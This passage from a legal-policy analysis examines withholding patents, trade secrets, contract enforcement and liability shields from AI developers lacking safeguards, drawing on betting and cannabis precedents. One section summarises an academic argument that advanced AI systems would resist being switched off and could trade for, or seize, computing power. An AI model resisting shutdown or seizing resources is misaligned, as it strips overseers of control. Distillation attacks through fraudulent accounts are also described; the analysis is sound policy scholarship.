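Bagley worries mainly about uncertainty. Patents already have unclear boundaries, and a vague conduct test would make them less valuable to honest inventors as well as careless ones. A good-faith buyer could lose a patent because of the seller's behaviour. She concludes that any such test should develop cautiously, and that it works best where legislators agree enough about the misconduct to write it into a statute. No comparable agreement exists on most AI safeguards, and treaty limits on patent exclusions would further narrow legislators' options.

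### How much frontier developers would lose

Companies and inventors filed 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025, according to IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026). Samsung filed the most. Google's lead over the other frontier developers is even larger worldwide than in the United States.

| Developer | US AI applications, 2025 | Worldwide AI applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
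| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | None | None |
| DeepSeek | None | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic together filed about 5% as many US patent applications as Google. OpenAI's total is rising (IFI Claims found fewer than five patents from the company about two years earlier), but OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively. A defensive patent earns no royalties but deters rivals from suing, because they may face a countersuit. Refusing OpenAI such patents would therefore expose it to more lawsuits without reducing its income from customers. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has said that "patents are for the weak".

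The safeguard in the earlier example costs $200 million a year. The threat of getting no new US patents would justify that cost only if patenting a year's inventions were worth $200 million more to the developer than keeping them secret. For Anthropic, which filed seven applications, that advantage would have to be nearly $29 million per application. For Google, it would have to be about $300,000, which is more plausible, though many of Google's applications may have little to do with frontier models.

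Even $300,000 may be too high an estimate for software. Bagley cites James Bessen and Michael Meurer, who estimated that by the late 1990s the risk of patent lawsuits cost public companies more than their patents earned them, except in chemicals and pharmaceuticals. The estimate suggests that software patents bring in little, though a company that gave up its own patents could still be sued by others. The Supreme Court weakened software patents further in 2014 with *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, which ruled out patents on abstract ideas carried out by computer. Bregman-Eschet and colleagues note that the justices gave no clear test for which software patents survive. A patent on a training method might therefore fail in court even if its owner had every safeguard.

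The influence a government would gain by refusing patents is thus unrelated to how dangerous a company's models are. It would have some influence over Google, very little over Anthropic or OpenAI, and none over xAI or DeepSeek unless they started to patent.

### From patents to secrecy

Developers who can't get patents will keep more of their inventions secret where they can, but how much would change depends on the invention. Many training methods are probably secret already, because they run inside the developer's own data centres, where rivals can't see them, and because a patent is hard to enforce when the developer can't easily see whether rivals are copying the method. A visible feature, such as the way an AI agent asks a user for permission, can't stay secret after release, and without a patent rivals would copy it.

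Refusal would matter most for inventions between these extremes. One of Google's 2025 patent applications covers a system for routing requests to different models. Customers can't see how it works, but an employee who leaves could take the idea to a competitor. A patent would let Google publish the method and still sue imitators. If the application were refused, Google would have more reason to restrict who knows the method and rely on trade secret law.

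Companies differ in how readily they replace patents with other protections. *Patenting Elasticities* argues that well-funded companies tend to patent in bulk even when substitutes are available, and then add other protections. Google fits that description. OpenAI and Anthropic are also well funded but patent little, perhaps because a patent can take years to be granted and a training method may be obsolete by then. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims told Axios that some AI companies build large portfolios, while others hold a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets. Being refused patents would matter little to developers that already rely on secrecy.

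The public would lose some information. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so outside researchers and regulators can read them. Google's hundreds of applications reveal more about its work as a whole than Anthropic's handful, which reveal little. The loss would matter most for inventions that make models safer, such as better ways to detect misuse, because other developers could no longer learn them from the applications. A legislature could exempt safety inventions. Like the bomb's patent lawyers, developers would then have an incentive to mischaracterize their inventions, in this case by presenting ones that mostly serve other purposes as safety inventions.

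Some developers might publish their methods even if they couldn't patent them. An invention must be new to qualify for a patent, so publishing a method stops rivals from patenting it later. OpenAI could protect itself this way if it really wants patents only for defence. But publishing also reveals the method to rivals, so it makes sense mainly when they are about to discover it themselves.

Less disclosure is sometimes desirable. A government may not want anyone to publish a technique that makes models better at breaking into computer networks, just as Congress did not want bomb designs in the patent files. But the atomic statute still requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time, and officials must keep the report confidential. An AI law could refuse patents and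 require similar reports. The requirement would have to apply to developers that never wanted patents, so the government would need fines or another penalty to enforce it.

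## Removing trade secret and copyright protection from models

Most frontier developers rely on secrecy more than patents, so the legal right that matters most to them is being able to take legal action against people who steal their secrets. A law that took this right away from developers that lack safeguards would remove a protection their business depends on.

### What a developer owns

Gatto and Walter's *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?* lists model weights, training methods and curated training data among the things that can be trade secrets in the United States. Even data from public sources can qualify if the developer's selection is secret and gives it an advantage. The owner can sue a thief under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act or state law, and prosecutors can bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In a California trade secret case about low-carbon fuel technology, a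 jury awarded $604.9 million and the judge added $195 million.

Trade secret law already protects only owners who take reasonable steps to keep their information secret, so a developer that leaves its model weights on an open server may have no trade secret to enforce. But judges decide what is reasonable by considering the business's own interests, not the harm a stolen model could do to other people. A legislature worried about theft could raise that standard for frontier model weights. It would need a new rule to make protection depend on safeguards unrelated to secrecy, such as testing a model before release.

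Copyright in model weights is doubtful, for two reasons that Henderson and Lemley (2024) give in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Copyright also doesn't cover purely functional things, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also just numbers, but Henderson and Lemley point out that, unlike weights, it comes from code that a programmer wrote. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes copyright in weights as unlikely, though no precedent has settled the matter.

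In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices.

The software that runs a model probably does qualify for copyright, but this protects the developer very little, because anyone who has the weights can usually run them with different software. Removing copyright alone might therefore take away almost nothing, and most of the law's effect would have to come from removing trade secret protection.

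### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but their terms of service forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that those terms give AI companies much legal protection. The companies have no copyright in the outputs, and some US courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a rival who never accepted the terms can train on outputs that a customer posts online.

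Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes accounts with identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in a way that could help train another model. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Just Security reports that others replaced them within hours.

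Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) puts the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, but he did not explain how the government knew. China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations in September and called distillation a neutral technique. American companies also distill each other's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

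Whether distillation counts as trade secret theft is an open question. The law allows reverse engineering, so a rival can argue that it only bought access to a public product and studied how it behaved. Beck Reed Riden's article cites a 2020 appeals court decision as a counterpoint, *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The judges held that collecting data on a scale no person could manage might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. No published decision has applied this reasoning to distillation.

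Developers' choices in court suggest they don't rate the trade secret claim highly. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued people who had tried to extract the assistant's hidden instructions by asking it for them. According to the law firm Steptoe, OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims after the defendants moved to dismiss them, while its contract claims survived a later motion. OpenEvidence made no trade secret claim in a second case, alleging that a competitor had used more than 600 questions to imitate its model.

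### What would change without these rights

Suppose a statute denied trade secret and copyright protection to the weights, data and training methods of any developer who trains a frontier model without the required safeguards. The effect would depend on how someone obtained the model.

| What happens | Legal response today | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks into the developer's computers and copies the weights | Hacking and trade secret charges, and lawsuits | Hacking charges, and a lawsuit over damage to the computers |
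| An employee with access to the weights takes them to a rival | Trade secret charges, and lawsuits against the employee and perhaps the rival | A contract lawsuit against the employee |
| A rival distils the model through false accounts | A contract lawsuit and an untested trade secret claim | A contract lawsuit |
| A company knowingly buys stolen weights | Trade secret charges and a lawsuit | Very little, unless the company helped with the theft |

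The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies whether or not anyone owns the stolen data. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by misusing access they already have. So an engineer who already has access to the weights for work could probably copy them without committing a hacking offence.

Prosecutors have faced a similar gap. In 2009 Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer leaving Goldman Sachs, copied some of the bank's trading software. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012 because the trade secret offence didn't then cover software the bank used only internally, and the law on stolen goods covered only physical objects. Congress widened the trade secret offence later that year.

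The Economic Espionage Act, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets their owners sue, share one definition of a trade secret. If Congress declared that an unsafe model contained no trade secrets, it would remove the Espionage Act's criminal penalties for stealing them along with the developer's right to sue. Anyone drafting a withholding law would have to account for this.

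The buyer of stolen weights would gain the most. It is already hard to sue a company that ends up with stolen information. In February 2026, a federal court in California dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI was liable for secrets taken by xAI's former employees, but let xAI amend its complaint. According to Gatto and Walter, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged the theft or used the secrets. Without trade secret law, a company could openly advertise a service running on stolen weights.

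Novelists and newspapers might still be able to sue that company. Models sometimes memorise parts of the works in their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains a copy of a work, anyone who copies the weights infringes the author's copyright. Developers are unlikely to welcome this argument, since it would mean that their own models infringe too.

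A developer that didn't legally own its weights could still protect them by encrypting them, restricting which employees can reach them, and selling access without giving customers the file. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that this is harder once a model is on sale, because developers serve customers by putting the weights on rented chips in shared data centres in many places, and a thief who gets the file can run the model at negligible cost.

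The law would thus hurt a developer with weak security far more than one with strong security, which is useful if the legislature wants better security. But if it wants developers to test their models, one with excellent security would lose little by not testing.

### Whether unsafe models would spread

The main objection to removing these protections is that it would help imitators spread unsafe models. The copies could also be more dangerous than the originals. Anthropic warns that models made by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a thief publishes a model's weights, the release cannot be undone.

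How serious this is depends on how many thieves the law currently deters. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of careless developers lose their weights to theft each year, and that the figure would rise to 8% if theft carried less legal risk. Suppose also that better security cuts the risk to 1%. If the law persuades a share s of careless developers to improve their security, it reduces theft overall only when

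s × 1% + (1 − s) × 8% < 5%

That requires persuading at least 43% of careless developers. But if the law now deters few thieves, and the risk would rise only from 5% to 5.5%, persuading about 11% would be enough. The 11% figure is more plausible if the thieves are foreign intelligence services, which don't worry much about American lawsuits. The 43% figure is more plausible if they are American rivals or departing employees, who have money and careers to lose.

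Supporters of the law could reply that the threat of losing protection matters before training, when investors decide whether to fund it. An investor who expects an unsafe model to have no legal protection will insist on safeguards first, so the unprotected model will never be built.

The threat to remove these protections works only if investors believe the government will carry it out. Once a developer has trained an unsafe model, removing protection would make a dangerous system easier to steal, so officials would have good reason to relent. Investors can foresee that and ignore the threat. A statute that removed the rights automatically would be more credible, because an accused thief could invoke it in court regardless of what officials wanted. But Congress could still restore the protection, and it acted quickly to close a gap in trade secret law after the Aleynikov case.

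Recent proposals in Congress aim to increase protection for models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a House bill that would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on stopping distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls on Congress to pass a second bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and argues that slowing foreign copying would give American developers more time to make their models safe. Legislators who accept that argument would find it very hard to let anyone copy an American model as a penalty for its developer skipping a test.

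The threat of losing these protections also has to matter to investors. Those who trust the developer's security, or expect the model to be obsolete within a year, won't put much value on the right to sue someone who steals it.

A legislature could reduce the risk of spread by keeping theft a crime and taking away only the developer's right to damages. Thieves and their customers could still go to prison. But the developer would then keep much of the benefit of trade secret law, since the criminal penalties would go on protecting its weights, and it would have less reason to add the safeguard. (Courts have also treated trade secrets as constitutional property, which limits how far Congress could go in either version.)

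### Orders to delete a model

The nearest precedent comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has made companies destroy models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, had misled customers about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the face recognition models it had developed with customers' photos.

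A year later, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental consent. They agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data and to pay $1.5 million.

The third case, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, was mainly about missing precautions. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy or train its staff properly, and that employees had followed and accused innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

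Deleting a model hurts its developer much more than the loss of ownership, since the developer can't sell a model that no longer exists. A developer that has only lost its trade secrets can carry on as before if nobody steals the weights. Deletion also leaves fewer copies of a dangerous model. In that respect it is closer to direct regulation than to withholding legal protection, and it requires an official to bring a case and check that no copy survives. It doesn't remove weights that have already leaked.

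It is hard to tell from these cases whether the FTC could force a company to delete a frontier model. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on how far the agency's power extends. The models were small and specialised, and Everalbum had already closed its app. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would fight an order to delete it, and its customers, which may include government departments, would probably take its side.

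### Evidence from works that AI makes alone

US copyright law already doesn't protect works that an AI system makes without a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author.

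Haberny (2026) reports in *Protecting AI-Driven Innovation In Life Sciences IP* that the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. That left the ruling in place but did not mean the Court agreed with it. The appeals court also did not settle how much a person must contribute when working with AI. The Copyright Office says a prompt alone is usually not enough.

Denying copyright to AI output has not visibly slowed the use of AI. The Copyright Office announced its policy in March 2023, and Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since then. But this is weak evidence about the effect of withholding legal protections, because nobody knows how fast AI use would have grown with copyright. Many customers want an answer, a summary or some internal software, and don't need to stop others from copying it. Those who do can often get copyright in the parts they write or substantially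 rework. The rule also denies copyright to the customer, so it puts little pressure on the developer.

Developers have spent billions of dollars on models whose weights probably have no copyright protection, so copyright in weights can't be essential to investment. But trade secret law protected those weights the whole time, so this spending doesn't show what investors would do without trade secret protection.

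### Denying property to AI systems

Some legislators want to bar AI systems themselves from owning property, as in a 2025 Ohio bill that would also declare that AI systems are not legal persons. Such a law would not affect developers' rights. If an AI agent earned money, the money would belong to the company or person running it, so the ban would give developers no new reason to add safeguards.

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue that future AI systems should have property rights because this would make people safer. They mean systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, act on their own and pursue goals that conflict with ours. People would want to switch such a system off, and it would have reason to resist, which would give people still more reason to switch it off. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking first although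 both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein think that threatening the system with punishment wouldn't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it.

They propose trade as the solution. If AI systems could make enforceable contracts, they might exchange a medical discovery, for example, for computing power to use towards their own goals. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and both would expect to gain more from continuing to trade than from attacking. The systems would need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to bring some lawsuits to protect those earnings from extortion. Owning property would also give them something to lose, so fines could deter them.

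The obvious danger is that an AI system could use its wealth to gain power over people. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously but think it less likely than it first seems. Even if AI systems became better than people at every task, they might still pay people to do some of the work, because the systems' time would be more valuable elsewhere. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that trade could continue, but it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. Trade also keeps the peace only while fighting is risky or takes a lot of resources. A system that could seize all the computing power it wanted at little risk would have no reason to buy it, and no court could make it pay damages afterwards.

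## Refusing to enforce contracts, trademarks and bankruptcy protection

Governments have sometimes refused to enforce an entire trade's contracts, register its trademarks or protect its companies in bankruptcy. British courts would not enforce bets from 1845 until 2007, and the US federal government still refuses several protections to most cannabis sellers. For most of that time neither government offered a way to earn the protection back, so the courts treated honest and dishonest bookmakers alike. The two cases therefore show more about how a trade manages without courts, and what harm results, than about whether firms would add safeguards to regain protection.

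### Betting debts in Britain

The Gaming Act 1845 made gambling contracts void, but betting itself was not a crime. Neither a bookmaker owed money for a losing bet made on credit nor a customer owed winnings could sue for payment.

Many bookmakers responded by taking the money in advance. Cash betting shops spread quickly through the larger towns between 1845 and 1853, and an English royal commission later reported that people usually blamed the Act. The commission thought that a court ruling against sweepstakes, which were popular in pubs, might also have pushed their promoters into betting. Parliament had meant the Act to discourage gambling, and in 1853 it banned the shops. History Today's *A Bit of a Flutter* describes how cash betting away from the racecourse still became a commercial business during more than a century of prohibition, until legal betting shops opened in May 1961.

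Betting on credit remained legal. Bookmakers who offered it commonly asked for references before opening an account and limited what a new customer could owe. If a customer still didn't pay, the bookmaker could complain to the Tattersalls Committee, which The Independent described as about half a dozen anonymous men and the only recourse for either side. The committee had no legal power to collect a debt, but racing's authorities excluded people who defied its rulings.

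That threat could be serious. In *Hill v William Hill (Park Lane) Ltd* (1949), the customer owned racehorses. Exclusion would have prevented him from running them in his own name or attending race meetings, and reputable bookmakers would probably have refused his bets. He promised to pay by instalments so that the bookmaker wouldn't report him, but the House of Lords refused to enforce even that promise. Customers who didn't mind being excluded from racing had much less to fear from the committee.

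Lenders faced a similar risk after 1892, when Parliament extended the rule to some promises connected with gambling debts. CMS Law-Now's *Tamimi v Khodari* (2009) describes a bank manager who personally lent money to a gambler at a casino, charging 10% interest over a few days. About £240,000 was still unpaid when they fell out in 2007. The gambler argued that the debt was unenforceable, but he lost because the contract hadn't required him to gamble with the money. A lender could thus keep the courts' protection by leaving the loan's purpose out of the agreement.

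Britain's betting trade grew large while bets were unenforceable. The country had roughly 15,000 betting shops by the late 1960s, and William Hill listed its shares in London in 2002, five years before it could sue a customer over a bet. Legalising cash betting in 1961 led to thousands of shops within a few years, while the number changed little after bets became enforceable in 2007. The criminal ban had evidently held the trade back far more than the courts' refusal to enforce bets. But betting shops take the customer's money before the race, so they need the courts less than any other part of the trade.

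Much of the harm fell on customers. Payment in advance protects a bookmaker from customers who won't pay, but winners still depend on the bookmaker's honesty. The Independent's *Gambling report recommends stronger legal powers for punters* explains that customers relied on voluntary arbitration, and that a shop could avoid paying by claiming an obvious error in the odds. The law also stopped developing. Maitland Chambers' *Philip Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Ltd (T/A Crockfords Club)* (2014) notes that when a professional gambler sued a casino for his winnings, English judges had hardly any precedents on what counts as cheating.

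Parliament changed course with the *Gambling Act 2005* (2005), under which a contract can be enforced even if it concerns gambling. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard (2002), attributed the government's review of gambling to changing social attitudes, online commerce, the threat of internet gambling and British bookmakers moving abroad. By 2005, according to Mondaq's *COMPARATIVE GUIDE*, the government regarded gambling as a morally neutral form of adult entertainment.

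The same Act created a Gambling Commission, which licenses operators and can cancel an individual bet that was substantially unfair. Parliament thus replaced a blanket refusal to enforce bets with direct regulation and a narrow power to cancel them. The private system shrank almost at once. The British Horseracing Authority, racing's governing body, announced in *TATTERSALLS COMMITTEE REMOVED FROM THE RULES OF RACING* (2008) that it would stop excluding people over new betting debts because bookmakers could now go to court. The committee survived as an arbitration service, since bookmakers at racecourses need an independent one to keep their licences. Gamblers now sue each other as well, as in *Alan David Solomon v Alan Spence* (2026), a High Court claim over bets from 2018 to 2022.

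### State-licensed cannabis in the United States

Cannabis is a harder case to interpret, because the federal government both bans the trade and refuses to help it. Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and until April 2026 nearly all cannabis was in Schedule I, the strictest. Forty states still allow medical sales, and about half allow sales to any adult. The federal government has refused to help state-licensed companies in four main ways.

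| Refusal | Reason | What companies do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark registration | The trademark office registers only names that a company uses in lawful trade | Register the name with a state, or federally for clothing and other lawful goods |
| Bankruptcy | A trustee would have to manage and sell an illegal drug | Ask a state court to appoint a receiver, who runs or sells the business |
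| Ordinary tax deductions | Section 280E of the tax code denies them to sellers of Schedule I and II drugs | Count as many costs as possible as the cost of producing the goods, which still reduces tax |
| Most banking | Handling money from drug sales can be money laundering | Pay fees to one of the few hundred banks and credit unions that accept them, or deal in cash |

Legal sales grew anyway, from under $5 billion in 2014 to about $30 billion in 2024 by industry estimates.

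Section 280E is the most expensive of these refusals for many shops. Suppose a shop sells $10 million of cannabis a year, pays $6 million for its stock and spends $3 million on rent and wages. An ordinary company with the same $1 million profit would owe $210,000 at the 21% federal rate. Under section 280E, the shop can deduct the cost of its stock but not its rent or wages, so it owes 21% of $4 million, or $840,000. If rent and wages rose to $3.4 million, the shop would owe the same tax on a profit of only $600,000 and lose money after tax. If such expenses come to 30% of sales across a $30 billion industry, the rule costs sellers about $1.9 billion a year.

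The tax favours growers over shops because a grower can count most of its wages and electricity as production costs. It also favours companies with enough capital to survive years of thin profits. Marijuana Moment, a cannabis news site, reports that six companies run more than half of Pennsylvania's medical dispensaries. However, the state also limits the number of licences, which would concentrate the trade under any tax rule.

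The other refusals mainly make borrowing more expensive. A failing cannabis company can't reorganise under federal bankruptcy law, and a state receiver has less power to hold off creditors in other states. Lenders therefore want buildings or equipment as collateral, and often charge interest above 10%. Losing a federal trademark does less harm, because a company can't lawfully ship cannabis to another state and a state registration covers the market where it sells.

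Judges have sometimes refused to enforce cannabis contracts too. In 2012 an Arizona judge declined to make a Colorado dispensary repay $500,000 in loans, because the lenders had knowingly financed marijuana sales. Colorado responded the next year with a law that stops its courts from voiding a contract merely because it concerns cannabis the state allows, and California later passed a similar law. A company that one government refuses to help can often get help from another. British bookmakers had no other government to turn to and built private institutions instead.

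### Separating the refusals from the ban

Banks avoid cannabis companies chiefly because they fear prosecution for money laundering, so that burden comes from the criminal ban. The extra tax under Section 280E applies whether or not anyone is prosecuted. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. That left medical sellers with little fear of prison, but they still paid the extra tax in full. An AI law that left development legal would have effects more like the tax than the banking problem.

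The Justice Department (2026) announced in April that it was moving state-licensed medical marijuana, and cannabis products approved as medicines, to Schedule III. The final rule, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), took effect on 28 April and exempts holders of state medical licences from section 280E. Manatt's *DOJ Reclassifies Medical Marijuana, Launches Broader Rescheduling and Federal Registration Process* explains that the rule also removes the criminal exposure that came with Schedule I status. Because the ban and the tax ended together for medical sellers, researchers won't be able to tell from any later growth in their business which of the two had held them back.

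Companies that sell to adults but have no medical licence gained nothing. They still pay the tax and risk federal enforcement, and companies with both medical and adult-use licences have the most complicated position, according to Saul Ewing's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*. A hearing on moving all marijuana to Schedule III was due to begin in June. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reports that both sides had filed their final briefs by early November and were waiting for the judge's decision. In May, Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked a federal appeals court to review the April rule (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

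The April rule is closer to a safeguard condition than anything in the history of betting, because a seller's tax bill now depends on its licence. The rule also creates a quick route to federal registration, in which the DEA accepts a state licence as conclusive proof that the state has authorised the business. The registration lapses automatically if the state suspends the licence. An AI statute could treat approval from a private certifier the same way, so the government would not have to inspect every developer itself.

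However, conditions can fit a trade badly. To satisfy a 1961 drug treaty, registered cannabis growers must sell their crop to the DEA at a nominal price and buy it back. Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that the new federal rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for cannabis.

A legislature could also copy section 280E and deny deductions to AI developers without safeguards. Anthropic's revenue and adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 imply costs of about $14.7 billion. If half of those costs weren't deductible, the company would owe about $1.5 billion more in tax at the 21% rate, which is nearly all of its $1.62 billion in adjusted operating income. This is a rough estimate, since taxable income differs from adjusted operating income. The penalty would grow with the business, and the developer couldn't replace the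 deduction with secrecy or a private agreement, but it would effectively be a fine.

### Trademarks and bankruptcy for AI developers

Refusing to register a trademark would do little harm to a well-known AI company, because American courts also protect unregistered names. If a statute removed that protection as well, anyone could sell a chatbot under the name Claude or ChatGPT. The developer would lose some sales, but customers who thought they were buying the original would also be at risk, because the impostor's model might have no safeguards.

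Bankruptcy protection matters to a developer mainly when it is close to failing, so a healthy company would care little about losing it, though its lenders would care more. American bankruptcy law holds off creditors and lets a company abandon expensive contracts and pay only part of the resulting damages. Without it, each creditor would try to seize whatever it could before the others did. A failed frontier developer's assets would include its model weights, and a hurried sale to the highest bidder could put a dangerous model in worse hands.

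### Contracts for computing power

Frontier developers depend on contracts far more than on patents. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, higher than Tully's $630 billion. That is about six times the cash Anthropic has on hand, and nearly 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Suppliers rely on money that Anthropic has not yet earned, and some borrow against such promises. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 against its chips and its customers' contracts.

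No government has refused to enforce these contracts because a developer lacked safeguards, so the likely effect has to be inferred from the betting and cannabis industries. Suppose a supplier spends $40 billion on a data centre and a developer promises to pay $10 billion a year for six years. After two years, better chips halve the market price of computing power. If courts enforce the contract, the supplier still collects $60 billion. If they don't, the developer can threaten to leave unless the supplier halves the price for the remaining four years, which would reduce the total to $40 billion. That covers the cost of construction but leaves nothing for electricity or interest. A lender who foresaw this wouldn't finance the data centre on the original terms.

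The substitutes for legal enforcement that worked for bookmakers would only partly work for AI developers. Anthropic could pay in advance, but all its cash would cover only about 16% of its commitments. Reputation would help, since suppliers would remember a broken promise and Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more computing power. But a bettor usually owed a small sum compared with the value of staying in racing, and had to settle it quickly. A developer that could save $20 billion by breaking a contract might accept the damage to its reputation, and one close to failure would have no future business to protect.

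Suppliers could instead take shares in the developer, as Amazon and Google have done with Anthropic, so that they profit if it does well. A developer could also build its own data centres or sign contracts under the law of a country that would enforce them. Google already owns much of its computing capacity, so a refusal to enforce contracts would hurt it less than it would hurt rivals that rent.

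Suppliers would probably still sign some contracts, but for shorter periods, at higher prices and with more money up front. If the risk added 0.25% to the price of $800 billion of contracts spread over ten years, it would cost Anthropic $200 million a year, as much as the safeguard in the earlier example. An increase of 5% would cost $4 billion a year, over 130 times the generous $30 million assumed for its patents. On these figures, refusing to enforce contracts would put far more pressure on Anthropic than withholding patent protection, provided that courts reliably refused.

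Refusing to enforce contracts could also work earlier, before suppliers build anything. If a contract were enforceable only when the developer had an approved safeguard at signing, suppliers and their lenders would ask for proof of one first. They couldn't count on officials to relent, because the developer itself could escape the contract by showing that it had lacked the safeguard.

That incentive becomes a problem if the condition continues after signing. A developer that regretted an expensive contract could drop the safeguard to get out of it, and the supplier would bear the loss. A legislature could prevent this by letting suppliers sue a developer that lacks the safeguard, but not letting that developer sue them. The developer could not then stop a supplier from selling its promised chips to a higher bidder, which would hurt the developer during a shortage. But the supplier's money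 would be safe, so it would have little reason to check the safeguards.

The law would also be difficult to draft. Most computing power has many uses, so the parties could avoid a law against enforcing contracts "to train unsafe models" by leaving training out of the agreement, as in the casino loan. The legislature would also have to decide whether to include existing contracts. When Parliament made bets enforceable in 2007, it left older bets alone. A law that spared older computing contracts would not affect the $800 billion that Anthropic has already committed. If the law included them, much of the loss would fall on banks and other investors who had financed data centres before it existed. They would lobby hard against it, and developers could reasonably doubt that the government would ever let it take effect.

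## Liability shields with safety conditions

A legislature can withhold a liability shield only if developers have one or want one it offers. Courts already enforce developers' contracts and patents, but no federal statute expressly protects developers from lawsuits over what their models do. The legislature would therefore have to create the shield and then deny it to developers without safeguards.

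The shield is worth as much to a developer as the liability it removes, which was $500 million a year in the earlier example. The real figure depends on which claims victims can win under current law.

### What people can sue developers for now

Most lawsuits over harm from AI rest on state law. Victims can sue for negligence or bring a product liability claim, which can succeed without proof of carelessness if the product was defective. But courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

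In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The same month as the Florida ruling, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, but the journalist hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that the system makes mistakes.

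Copyright has cost Anthropic far more than injury claims have. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, which its insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses without limit, and the FTC has sent it an investigative demand. A shield against claims for injury and property damage would not apply to any of these.

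A developer can't protect itself from a negligence claim just by doing what its rivals do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner lost because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could judge AI developers against voluntary standards in the same way, including the risk management framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency. If they are right, a developer that follows a good standard already has some protection in court, so a formal shield would add less.

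### Section 230

An existing liability shield, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, might cover some AI output. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed on Facebook can sue the user who wrote the post but usually not Facebook. A service doesn't have to take any precautions to qualify.

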